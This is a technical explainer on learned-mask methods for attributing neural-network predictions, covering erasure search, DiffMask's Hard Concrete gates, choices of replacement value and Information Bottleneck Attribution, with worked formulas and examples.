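# Learned masks over inputs and hidden states for attributing model decisions

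## What it means to attribute a decision by dropping parts of the input

Learned masking is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of a trained neural network. A researcher removes as much of the input as possible without changing the prediction, and treats what remains as the explanation. The researcher can also remove intermediate vectors that the network computes. To determine what to remove, an optimizer sets a number between 0 (drop) and 1 (keep) for each part. Each number is called a gate, and the full set of gates is called a mask.

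### One sentence inside a model

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) gives an example with a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. For the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun.", the classifier assigns a probability of 0.979 to "positive" and 0.021 to "negative".

The classifier splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This sentence has five, not counting punctuation. The classifier turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, usually mixing in information from other positions. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, so a 12-layer model produces 60 hidden states for the five words. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "fun" may well carry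 information about "great", so dropping a word is different from dropping the hidden state at its position.

Attribution means giving each of these parts, words or states, a score for its role in one prediction. Scoring by removal needs a measure of how far the prediction moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) · ln( p(k) / q(k) )

Here p is the original distribution over the labels and q is the distribution after the removal. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. If dropping "also" moved the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.95, the divergence would be about 0.011. If dropping "great" moved it to 0.55, the divergence would be about 0.50, but comparing labels alone would miss this change because the label would still be "positive".

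### Erasure search

The simplest way to explain a decision by removal is erasure search, which looks for the smallest subset of the input that leaves the prediction unchanged when everything else is removed. Five tokens have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, which a laptop can test almost instantly, but each additional token doubles the count. A 25-token sentence has 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 subsets, and testing them all at a thousand model runs a second takes more than nine hours. At 40 tokens, it takes about 35 years. A search that starts with the smallest subsets can stop early if one token is enough, but that isn't guaranteed.

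In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) ran an exact search as a comparison for their own method, but only on a small recurrent classifier and on sentences of up to 25 words, which made up 54% of their data. Better algorithms are unlikely to make exact search practical in general. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) states, without a proof, that finding the best small subset is NP-hard for general non-convex functions, a class that includes neural networks. No known algorithm avoids the combinatorial explosion on every instance of such a problem.

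The obvious economy is to drop one token at a time. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of the word xᵢ as

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

the probability of the predicted label y on the full sentence minus its probability with xᵢ left out. A sentence of n words then costs n further model runs instead of 2ⁿ.

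Leave-one-out attribution fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a classifier returns 0.98 for "positive" whenever a sentence contains "great" or "fun", and 0.50 when it contains neither. If a five-word sentence contains both, removing "great" still leaves "fun", so "great" scores 0.98 − 0.98 = 0. "Fun" scores zero for the same reason, and the other three words also score zero. The prediction depends on "great" and "fun", but neither gets any credit because the procedure never removes both at once, which would lower the output by 0.48. This effect is called saturation, and De Cao and colleagues give it as one reason to distrust leave-one-out scores.

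A greedy search does a little better. It drops the least important word, recomputes the scores, and repeats until just before the prediction changes. Feng and colleagues called this input reduction and found that it often shrank inputs to one or two words, and that the remaining words were strange. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, a question-answering model gave the same answer to "did" as to the full question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers given such shortened questions scored 31.72, while those given the full questions scored 80.58 on the same scale. The importance scores also changed sharply between steps. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

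### What suffices, what is necessary, what the model used

The word "did" alone is enough to make that model give that answer, but that doesn't mean the model ignored the rest of the question when it had all of it. Erasure search shows only which parts of the input are enough to produce the answer, which is less than people usually want to learn from it.

A subset of the input is sufficient when the prediction from that subset alone stays within a small tolerance of the original. In the definition that *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* adopts, a subset is necessary when removing it and keeping everything else lowers the prediction to what the model returns with no input. Both definitions average over random fillers for the missing parts, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. In the made-up classifier above, "great" and "fun" are each sufficient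 alone, but neither is necessary. The pair is both sufficient and necessary.

Whether the model used a part is a question about the computation that ran on the full input. Removal experiments bear on it only indirectly, since they run the model on a different input. De Cao and colleagues built a toy task that makes the gap easy to see. The model receives a sequence of digits and has to determine whether one digit occurs more often than another, say 8s more often than 1s. Take the sequence 8, 8, 8, 1, 4:

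- A single 8, with everything else gone, still gives "yes". One 8 suffices.
- Dropping any one digit leaves the answer at "yes". Flipping it to "no" takes the removal of two 8s, so no digit is necessary by itself.
- A model that is right on more than 99% of test sequences, as theirs was, has to count all three 8s and the 1.

The model depended on the 1, even though that digit belongs neither to the smallest sufficient set nor to the smallest set whose removal flips the answer. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that a model did not use an input because it could have done without it.

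*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the same caution about a method that adds noise to a network's internal features. A score of zero for a region of an image guarantees that the prediction does not need that region, but the network might still use information from it when no noise is added.

People usually want an attribution to show what the model used. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation. An explanation that highlights "great fun" looks right whether or not the classifier relied on those words, while one that highlights "did" looks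 absurd but passes the sufficiency test. Whether the highlighted words make sense is therefore no test of a mask's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgment from faithfulness tests altogether, arguing that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

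### The shared recipe

Many explanation methods work by removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behavior it analyzes, and how it summarizes the effects of many possible removals as scores or a selected subset. Learned masks settle these choices with an optimization problem.

Somebody has to decide first what to gate, whether pixels, tokens or the hidden states at some layer. The next decision is the replacement value, because a network that expects five vectors needs something in all five places. For a token vector xᵢ with gate zᵢ and replacement value b, the model receives

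x̂ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b.

When zᵢ = 1, the network receives the token unchanged, and when zᵢ = 0, it receives only the reference value b. De Cao and colleagues point out that a vector of zeros is a neutral choice for b only if zeros carry no information for the particular network, so they learn b together with the gates. In their recent survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, and they ask anyone who publishes scores to publish the reference value too.

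Then comes a penalty on whatever the mask keeps. The optimizer could otherwise leave every gate open, since the entire input is trivially sufficient, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) notes. A second term holds the output in place. In outline, for a method that compares predictions by KL divergence, the cost to minimize is

amount kept + λ · KL( original prediction ‖ prediction from the masked input ),

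where λ sets how much change in the prediction one dropped token is worth. Gates that can take values between 0 and 1 let the optimizer follow the slope of this cost for all tokens at once, so a few hundred small steps can stand in for millions of subsets.

Fitting gates doesn't always find an optimal subset of tokens. On short sentences, where exact search is possible, De Cao and colleagues fitted gates to each sentence separately and found an optimal subset for 33% of the sentences. Token-level agreement with the exact search was higher, with an F1 score (a combined measure of wrongly kept and wrongly dropped tokens) of about 81%.

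The last step is to read the gates as scores. A mask on the sample sentence with "great" near 1 and the other words near 0 would mean that keeping only "great" preserves the output when the chosen value replaces the other words. It would not show whether "fun" also contributed to the output.

### From image masks to finished language models

Early erasure work on text did not use continuous gates. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) removed words, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. They also used reinforcement learning to look for a necessary set, the fewest words whose removal flips a decision. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them.

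Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced image masks learned by gradient descent. Their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the target class's score collapse, and their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. These are relaxed searches for a necessary and a sufficient set, respectively. They tried replacing the removed pixels with a constant color, random noise or blur. The learned masks could lower the score by introducing artifacts instead of removing evidence. One mask trained with the constant color left a pole intact but added sharp artifacts to the sky, which lowered the score just as well. To make such artifacts less likely, Fong and Vedaldi used blur, random jitter and smooth, low-resolution masks.

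Another line of work built the selection into the model. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. One picks words from a text, and the other predicts from those words alone. The selected words, called the rationale, have to be short and enough to make the prediction. For a beer review with five stars for looks, a suitable rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data had ratings but no marked rationales, so the cost function guided the selection, with one penalty for each selected word and another for each break between selected stretches. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it selected were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance.

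Yes-or-no selections are not differentiable, so Lei and colleagues had to estimate gradients from random samples with REINFORCE. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, kept the pair of networks but used gates that can be exactly 0 or 1 and still pass gradients. They also let the user set in advance what share of the text to keep. At 13% of the words, their precision on looks was 98.1%, compared with 94.8% for their reimplementation of the older method.

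These numbers are good, but they don't measure how well the method explains a model that already exists. A rationale model's predictor is trained to work from short selections of the text. Its rationales apply only to that selector and predictor, so they don't support claims about a separate classifier that read whole reviews. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) includes both arrangements among its baselines: one trains the selector and predictor together, and the other trains a predictor on full texts, freezes it, and then trains selectors to find the words that raise its score for each class. Building selection into the model also doesn't establish that its rationales are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to pass the same tests as an explanation produced afterwards.

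Researchers studying trained models next tried adding noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, learned how much random noise can be added to each word vector before a chosen hidden state changes. Their scores explain that hidden state, not the final prediction. Schulz and colleagues added noise inside image classifiers while preserving the classification score.

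De Cao and colleagues combined the two lines of work in a method called DiffMask. It applies the trainable gates of the rationale models, in a form known as the Hard Concrete distribution, to a trained network with frozen weights. Small added networks take the hidden states as input and predict which tokens to drop, and a variant drops hidden states instead. DiffMask minimizes the text kept under a limit on how far the output may move, whereas rationale models minimize prediction error under a limit on how much text they keep. The approach is still in use. For example, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares mask learning with gradient-based scores on language models.

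## Training gates that drop tokens completely

Erasure search needs gates that are exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent changes values in small steps. DiffMask therefore makes each gate random, so the optimizer can adjust the probabilities instead.

### Why a yes/no gate has no useful gradient

Suppose one adjustable number, γ, controls the gate for "also" in the sample sentence. The gate is 1 (open) when γ is above zero and 0 (closed) otherwise. Lowering γ from 0.7 to 0.69 leaves the gate open, so the masked input, the prediction and the number of kept tokens stay the same. The slope of the loss is zero everywhere except at γ = 0, where the loss jumps and has no slope, so a gradient-based optimizer would never move γ.

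Sampling the gates at random fixes this. If a gate is open with probability π, the training objective averaged over draws changes smoothly with π, even though each draw is still 0 or 1. Computing that average exactly would require running the model with all 2ⁿ masks of an n-token sentence, so the optimizer has to estimate its gradient from a few random masks.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced the same problem when they wanted to delete weights from a network during training. They found fault with the existing estimators:

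- REINFORCE tries random masks and makes the cheap ones more likely. Its estimates are noisy, because a single cost for a whole mask carries little information about any one gate.
- The straight-through estimator runs the model with hard 0s and 1s, then ignores the hard step when it computes slopes. The slopes are therefore biased.
- The binary Concrete distribution replaces the yes/no draw with a number strictly between 0 and 1. Slopes pass through it, but the gate never reaches zero.

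Their own solution, the Hard Concrete distribution, starts from a Concrete draw and changes it so that exact zeros become possible.

### Sample, stretch, clip

A Hard Concrete gate has a location γ, which the optimizer adjusts, and three settings that stay fixed: a temperature τ and two end points, l at or below 0 and r at or above 1. To draw a gate, the program first picks a random number u between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and computes

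s = sigmoid( (ln u − ln(1 − u) + γ) / τ ),

where sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). The result lies strictly between 0 and 1. A high γ pushes it toward 1, and a low temperature pushes it toward one end or the other. The program then stretches s to cover the range from l to r and clips whatever falls outside 0 to 1:

s̄ = s · (r − l) + l

z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on γ. Once u is fixed, z is an ordinary function of γ, so the optimizer can compute how a small change in γ would change the gate and the model's output.

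De Cao and colleagues set τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1, so the stretched value is 1.2s − 0.2. With γ = 0, a draw of u = 0.6 gives s = 0.884 and a gate of 0.86. A draw of u = 0.4 gives s = 0.116 and a stretched value of −0.06, which clipping raises to exactly 0. Because r is not above 1, these gates can be exactly 0 but never exactly 1. De Cao and colleagues chose this deliberately, since they only needed to tell zero from non-zero.

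The appendix of their paper prints the stretch with the end points reversed, as s · (l − r) + r. An implementation that used this formula would turn an s near 1 into about −0.2, so a high γ would drop the token. But the same appendix describes a high γ as favoring 1, which matches the formula above and the one in Louizos and colleagues' paper.

The chance that a gate stays open has a simple formula. The gate is zero when 1.2s − 0.2 ≤ 0, that is, when s is at most 1/6. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on u: ln u − ln(1 − u) must be at most −γ − 0.2 · ln 5. Since 0.2 · ln 5 is 0.322, the chance of a non-zero gate is

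P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(γ + 0.322).

Three tokens with different locations come out as follows.

| γ | Chance that the gate is not zero | Slope of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.580 | 0.244 |
| −2 | 0.157 | 0.133 |

The L0 penalty is the expected number of non-zero gates. Summing the middle column gives 0.995 + 0.580 + 0.157 = 1.73 tokens. Unlike a raw count, this sum changes smoothly with each γ, so lowering the second γ from 0 to −0.1 reduces it by about 0.024. The formula is also exact, so random draws are needed only to estimate the effect on the prediction.

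Values of γ are hard to interpret without the temperature and stretch, which also affect how often a gate is non-zero. In the attribution library Captum, *BinaryConcreteStochasticGates* has a default temperature of 2/3 and a stretch from −0.1 to 1.1. With those defaults, a gate at γ = 0 is non-zero 83% of the time instead of 58%.

Stretching and clipping would also work with other distributions, provided the probability that a stretched sample falls below zero is easy to compute. Bastings and colleagues used a stretched and clipped Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two shape parameters, in their rationale models.

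### Why a small gate is not a dropped token

A gate of 0.01 may hide very little of a token. With a replacement value b, the model receives 0.01 · x + 0.99 · b, which is still shifted from b toward the original vector x. If b is the zero vector, the model receives a faint copy of x, and a layer that rescales its inputs to a standard size, as transformer layers do, can restore almost all of it. x disappears from the formula only when the gate is exactly 0, and De Cao and colleagues warn that any non-zero gate, however small, may leak information.

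The penalty has to distinguish scaling a token down from removing it. An L1 penalty, which sums the gate values, would add 0.01 for a token scaled by 0.01 and 1 for a fully open gate, so an optimizer could avoid almost the entire penalty while the model still used the token. The L0 penalty depends only on the probability that a gate is nonzero, so scaling a token down without removing it does not lower the penalty.

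For the same reason, De Cao and colleagues use the chance of a non-zero gate as the attribution score. A score of 0.157 means that about 84% of random masks would remove the token completely. After training, Louizos and colleagues instead leave out the random term and the temperature, and clip sigmoid(γ) · (r − l) + l. With DiffMask's settings, that rule gives 0.99, 0.40 and 0 for the three tokens in the table. Heatmaps from the same trained gates can therefore differ depending on which number the researcher plots.

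### As few tokens as the limit on KL allows

If y is the original output and ŷ is the output from the masked input, DiffMask's task is to

minimize the expected L0, subject to KL(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m.

The researcher chooses the margin m. De Cao and colleagues set it to 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. Gradient descent can't enforce such a limit directly, so they put it into the cost with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

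expected L0 + λ · ( KL(y ‖ ŷ) − m ).

This is the Lagrangian of the problem. The optimizer lowers it by changing the gates and the replacement vector, and at the same time raises it by changing λ. The multiplier λ weights KL against the number of tokens kept, so at λ = 2, an increase of 0.5 in KL raises the Lagrangian as much as keeping one more token.

Suppose that λ is 2, m is 0.5 and the current masks give a KL of 0.8. The slope of the Lagrangian in λ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a plain gradient step raises λ by 0.03, to 2.03. The Lagrangian now weighs divergence slightly more, and if KL stays above 0.5, λ keeps rising until reopening some gates lowers the Lagrangian. If KL then falls to 0.4, λ drops by 0.01 per step and the optimizer can close gates again. De Cao and colleagues also used a rate of 0.1 for λ, but their optimizer rescales its steps, so their increments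 would have been different.

With a fixed λ, the researcher would have to find a suitable value by trial and error. The margin is easier to interpret, though 0.5 is loose. In the two-label example from the previous section, a fall in the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.55 gives a KL of about 0.50, so a mask could pass even if it brought the prediction close to flipping. The Lagrangian also uses one λ for the entire dataset, so it limits the average KL, and some sentences can exceed the margin. In practice, masking seems to have done little damage on average. When DiffMask dropped 46.3% of the input tokens, the F1 score of a 12-layer sentiment classifier went from 37.9% to 38.3%.

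Training also depends on where the gates start. De Cao and colleagues began with γ near 5, where each token has a 99.5% chance of staying, and called this fundamental for good convergence. This probably helps because few tokens are removed at first. In a 25-token sentence, a random mask keeps every token about 89% of the time at γ = 5, but only about once in 800,000 draws at γ = 0, where a typical mask removes ten or eleven tokens. Nearly every mask would then move the output far from the original, and it would be hard to tell which missing token caused the change. When the gates start open, the optimizer can try small removals while the model still works.

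*ConSA* (2026) still follows this practice, starting every gate at 5. It uses Hard Concrete gates to decide which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, can switch from full attention to a form that needs less compute.

### What the model receives instead

An explanation can be wrong even when a token's gate is exactly zero, because the model then receives a replacement value. If that value is unlike the values the model normally receives, the output may change even though the token carried no useful information.

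In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared how five ways of removing tokens affect accuracy. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Accuracy was highest when they replaced tokens with the special mask token used in pretraining, or blocked attention to the tokens' positions so that they could not affect other positions. Replacing tokens with zero vectors gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask token. Deleting tokens and closing the gap was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging the prediction over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse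 than the best method.

Even the mask token can produce inputs that never occurred during fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues give the example of a classifier fine-tuned on single words. If the mask token replaces the only word in an input, the prediction will depend largely on the random starting weights and other training choices, and so will any score that compares it with the original prediction. They propose training the classifier on extra copies of its data with random tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between the replacement methods they retested. It's a good option for someone about to train a classifier, but it doesn't explain a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

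Another common choice is an average vector, which is closer to what the model normally receives than zeros are. However, an average of many valid vectors need not resemble any of them. DiffMask instead learns the replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the clearest argument for doing so. It distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a prediction. The replacement deletes information the model needed, and it may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. A measure of importance should count only the effect of the deletion.

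They therefore look for the constant vector that does the least damage on average over a dataset. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, even a random one, because a random replacement's average damage is a weighted average of the damage from each constant it might produce, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. Any extra damage from using zeros or mean values must then be spoofing.

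Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large when they tested attention heads and other components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the learned constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, 33.0% of the damage that the average did, and 17.7% of the damage that a value from another random input did. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero replacement came from the zeros. The percentages may not carry over to word masks, because the study tested components rather than tokens, but the same argument applies.

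*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same kind of replacement, which takes little training. Each vector starts at the average over the task's dataset. Gradient descent then adjusts it for at most 1,000 steps of 20 examples each, ending early if the loss on held-out examples stops improving. Another option is to replace the token with random noise, which leads to a different way of measuring what the model received.

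### When the replacement vector contains the answer

Learning the replacement is risky when there is only one example to learn from. DiffMask normally learns its gates and replacement vectors over a whole dataset. De Cao and colleagues tested what this contributes by training the hidden-state version on a single example, still learning a replacement vector for each layer. The method dropped every hidden state, whichever layer they masked.

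If b fills every position at some layer, the layers above it compute the output from b alone. When there is only one output to reproduce, the optimizer can adjust b until those layers return it. The resulting mask solves the optimization problem very well, with zero states kept and KL within the margin, but it is useless as an explanation because the evidence for the prediction is now in b.

Li and Janson's definition has the same problem if the dataset contains only one input. The best constant for replacing a single hidden state is then that hidden state itself, so "removing" it changes nothing. Their argument requires a replacement that carries no information about the input, but a vector fitted to one input can carry all of that information.

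When De Cao and colleagues also removed the learned replacement vector b, the single-example version struggled to find any meaningful pattern, so fixing b in advance did not solve the problem in their setting. Learning b over thousands of sentences with different labels worked, because one vector can't produce all their outputs.

That protection is weaker when the labels are unbalanced. If nine in ten sentences were positive, a vector that pushed the model toward "positive" would let the optimizer drop nearly every token from most of them. A simple precaution is to run the model with b in every position and check for a confident prediction, which would suggest that b itself favors one label.

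### How close the gates come to exact search

De Cao and colleagues also tried REINFORCE in their 2020 comparison with exact erasure search on sentences of up to 25 words. They used a running average of past losses to reduce its noise.

| | REINFORCE | Hard Concrete gates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74.69 | 81.26 |
| Recall | 80.82 | 85.89 |
| F1 | 73.57 | 80.75 |
| Sentences solved optimally | 8.83% | 32.67% |
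| Tokens kept | 33.13% | 30.58% |

The first three rows measure token-by-token agreement with the exact search. Hard Concrete gates agreed more often, kept slightly fewer tokens and found an optimal solution almost four times as often. They still missed the optimum on two-thirds of the sentences, and the test used short sentences and a very small model.

Work by Hase and colleagues a year later suggests that REINFORCE was a weak baseline. They allowed each of several methods about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. One method, Gradient Search, fitted random gates to each input with an estimator closely related to the Concrete distribution. Another tried random subsets of the right size and kept the best.

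Random search outperformed Gradient Search. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the subsets from Gradient Search lowered the probability of the predicted label by 17.55 points on average, while those from random search raised it by 1.54 points. On documents of nearly 300 tokens, Gradient Search lowered the probability by 0.66 points and random search raised it by 1.51. On short movie-review sentences, where the researchers could check every subset, random search matched the result of exhaustive search to two decimal places.

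Gradient Search used a different estimator from DiffMask and targeted a preset share of kept tokens instead of penalizing the expected L0, so this comparison did not test DiffMask directly. It still weakens the case for gradients when the goal is to find one small subset of a single input. However, DiffMask needs gradients to train the networks that predict its gates, and random search does not provide them.

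### What newer estimators have changed

Li and Janson proposed Uniform Gradient Sampling as an alternative to Hard Concrete gates. Each gate has an estimated probability θ of belonging to the final set. With probability θ(1 − θ), the program draws the gate's value uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it sets the gate to exactly 0 or 1. Only the uniform draws supply gradients. A gate with θ = 0.5 gets such a draw 25% of the time, and one with θ = 0.99 gets it about 1% of the time, so most of the gradient samples come from undecided gates. On two GPT-2 tasks, this method found sets of connections with lower KL than Hard Concrete sampling did at any given size, whichever replacement value they used.

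*SafeSeek* (2026), which looks for the parts of language models responsible for safety behavior, still uses straight-through gates. It rounds each gate to 0 or 1 at a threshold such as 0.5, and treats the slope of the rounding step as 1 when computing gradients. Every run therefore uses a binary mask, and an L1 penalty no longer favors small nonzero gate values, because the model never receives them.

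The old complaint about biased slopes is still partly justified. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) compared a straight-through estimator with a smooth one for pruning a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The straight-through version had a perplexity of 30.58, compared with 21.27 for the smooth one (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Its average accuracy on the test tasks was 53.10%, compared with 55.04%.

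*Matryoshka attribution* replaces the L0 penalty with a sigmoid top-k mask, whose gates sum to a budget k drawn at random at every training step. According to the paper, the L0 penalty makes training unstable and requires laborious tuning.

These comparisons come from pruning and the search for circuits, where one mask serves many inputs. They give good reason to try other estimators on tokens, but they don't show how often those estimators would find the smallest sufficient subset of a sentence. The 2020 figure of 33% comes from one estimator and one small classifier, so it doesn't set a limit on what learned gates can do.

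## Adding noise instead of dropping, and measuring what gets through in bits

A Hard Concrete gate has to reach exactly zero to remove a token, because even a faint copy may carry all the information the model uses. Adding noise removes this requirement. If noise covers a faint signal, a later layer can't recover the signal by rescaling it, because the noise grows by the same factor. The gate can then take any value between 0 and 1, and the penalty can measure how much information gets through instead of counting the remaining tokens. Schulz and colleagues built such a gate for image classifiers in Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which scores each part of an image in bits.

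### Mixing each activation with noise

IBA works inside a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. After a chosen layer, the network holds a grid of locations with many numbers, or activations, at each one. Schulz and colleagues estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every activation from data, then replace each activation R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is a random draw from a normal distribution with the same μ and σ. In this formula λ is the gate, not the multiplier from the previous section. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise of a typical size.

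Matching the mean and variance keeps the noise in the range that later layers normally receive, while a vector of zeros may fall outside it. But the network still runs on inputs unlike those in its training. At λ = 0.5, averaging the signal with independent noise shrinks the standard deviation of Z to about 0.71σ. The noise at one location is also unrelated to the noise next to it, while neighboring activations from a real image usually resemble each other.

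The optimizer adjusts the gates to minimize

classification loss + β · information passed.

The classification loss is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct class, and β sets how heavily information is penalized. Each gate is the sigmoid of an adjustable number that starts at 5, so λ begins at about 0.993 and the network works almost normally at first. Fitting takes ten optimization steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise, so each heatmap needs 100 model runs. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during fitting, because some layers skip parts of the grid and unblurred masks developed a grid pattern. They score each location by adding up the information in all its activations, then stretch the map to the size of the image.

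The method fits a new mask to every image, which Sarpong and Commey describe as its drawback. A variant called the Readout Bottleneck instead trains a second network to predict the mask.

### An upper bound on the information

The information passed is the mutual information between R and Z, which measures how much Z reveals about R on average over all images:

I[R, Z] = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ].

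P(Z|R), the distribution of the noisy activations for one image, is normal with a known mean and spread. P(Z) is the mixture of these distributions over all images. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require integrating over every grid of activations the network might produce.

Schulz and colleagues substitute a simpler distribution, Q(Z), in which each activation is normal with its own μ and σ and independent of all the others. The effect of the substitution becomes visible if q(z) goes into both the numerator and the denominator:

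I[R, Z] = E[ ln( p(z|r) / p(z) ) ]

= E[ ln( p(z|r) / q(z) ) ] − E[ ln( p(z) / q(z) ) ]

= E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) ).

The last term subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative, so leaving it out cannot make the result smaller. The remaining term is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and IBA uses it as the penalty.

The independence assumption enters only through Q. The inequality holds for any Q, so a wrong assumption can make the information estimate too high but never too low. Assuming independence also makes the estimate a sum with one term per activation, which the heatmap requires.

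The bound can count the same information twice. Suppose one activation is normally distributed over images and λ is always 0.5. The true mutual information is then 0.5 bits, but the bound is 0.64 bits because Q ignores the reduced spread of Z. Now add a second activation that is an exact copy of the first, with its own noise. The two noisy values together carry only 0.79 bits, since the second mostly repeats the first, but the bound doubles to 1.28 bits. Activations in a real network share a good deal of information, so the absolute number of bits is probably too high in most heatmaps, though it is hard to say by how much.

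### The cost of one activation

Both P(Z|R) and Q(Z) are normal, so the cost of one activation has a short formula. If d is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the cost is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ · [ (1 − λ)² + λ²d² ] − ½.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits. For λ = 0.5 and an activation two standard deviations from the mean, the three terms are 0.693, 0.625 and −0.5, which add up to 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits.

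| λ | Cost at the mean (bits) | Cost two standard deviations away (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |

In the middle column, an activation exactly at its mean still transmits 0.46 bits at λ = 0.5, because Z has a narrower spread than Q. Under Q, the next layer could receive anything within a standard deviation or two of μ. With the gate half open, Z stays within half that range. A value near μ is then evidence that R was near μ, and it makes a large R unlikely. A classifier may depend on the information that an activation is close to its mean.

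The formula gives zero only at λ = 0, because at any other setting Z has a narrower spread than Q. The value is still very small when the gate is nearly closed. At λ = 0.01, it averages about 0.0002 bits per activation, or about 0.1 bits for 500 activations at one location.

The bound applies to an average over images, while a heatmap shows the terms for one image. The value for a single region therefore contributes to the bound but is not itself a bound.

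### What a score of zero guarantees

The method guarantees that if a region has zero bits, information from that region is not necessary for the network's prediction. Zero bits means λ = 0, so the region contained only noise when the network produced its answer. If the answer was still right, the network could produce it without the region. In one example from Schulz and colleagues, the faces of some monkeys have up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree has close to zero, so the network can recognize the monkeys without the tree.

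The unmodified network may still use the tree even when the tree is assigned zero bits, so concluding that it is unused would be hindsight bias. The risk is greatest when evidence is redundant. If a photograph shows two dogs, the optimizer can save bits by covering one with noise, and Schulz and colleagues warn that IBA may discard class evidence this way. Because the noise is random, repeated runs can also give slightly different maps.

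DiffMask compares the masked output with the model's original output, but IBA's loss rewards the correct label. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the correct class came first for 76.0% of test images without noise and for 98.4% with fitted masks, so the noise changed the network's top answer for at least 22% of the images. For those images, the map shows what information would be enough for the network to predict the correct label, not why it made the mistake. To explain a mistake, the loss should use the class that the network actually predicted.

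The result also depends on β. The information cost sums over every activation in the layer and is several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, so Schulz and colleagues express β in units of 1/k, where k is the number of activations. At β = 1/k, the model labeled every test image correctly. At 10/k, the masks passed about 4% of the initial information. At 100/k, they also removed evidence for the correct class, and accuracy fell to 42.7%. At 1000/k and above, the map was uniform and useless. Users have to try several values because β, unlike DiffMask's margin, does not directly set how far the output may move.

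### Removing tiles from images

To test the maps, Schulz and colleagues extended the degradation test. They cut an image into square tiles, add up the scores in each tile, and replace the tiles with a constant value, starting with the highest total. After each replacement, they run the unmodified network and record the probability of the target class. If the network relies on the highest-scoring tiles, the probability falls quickly.

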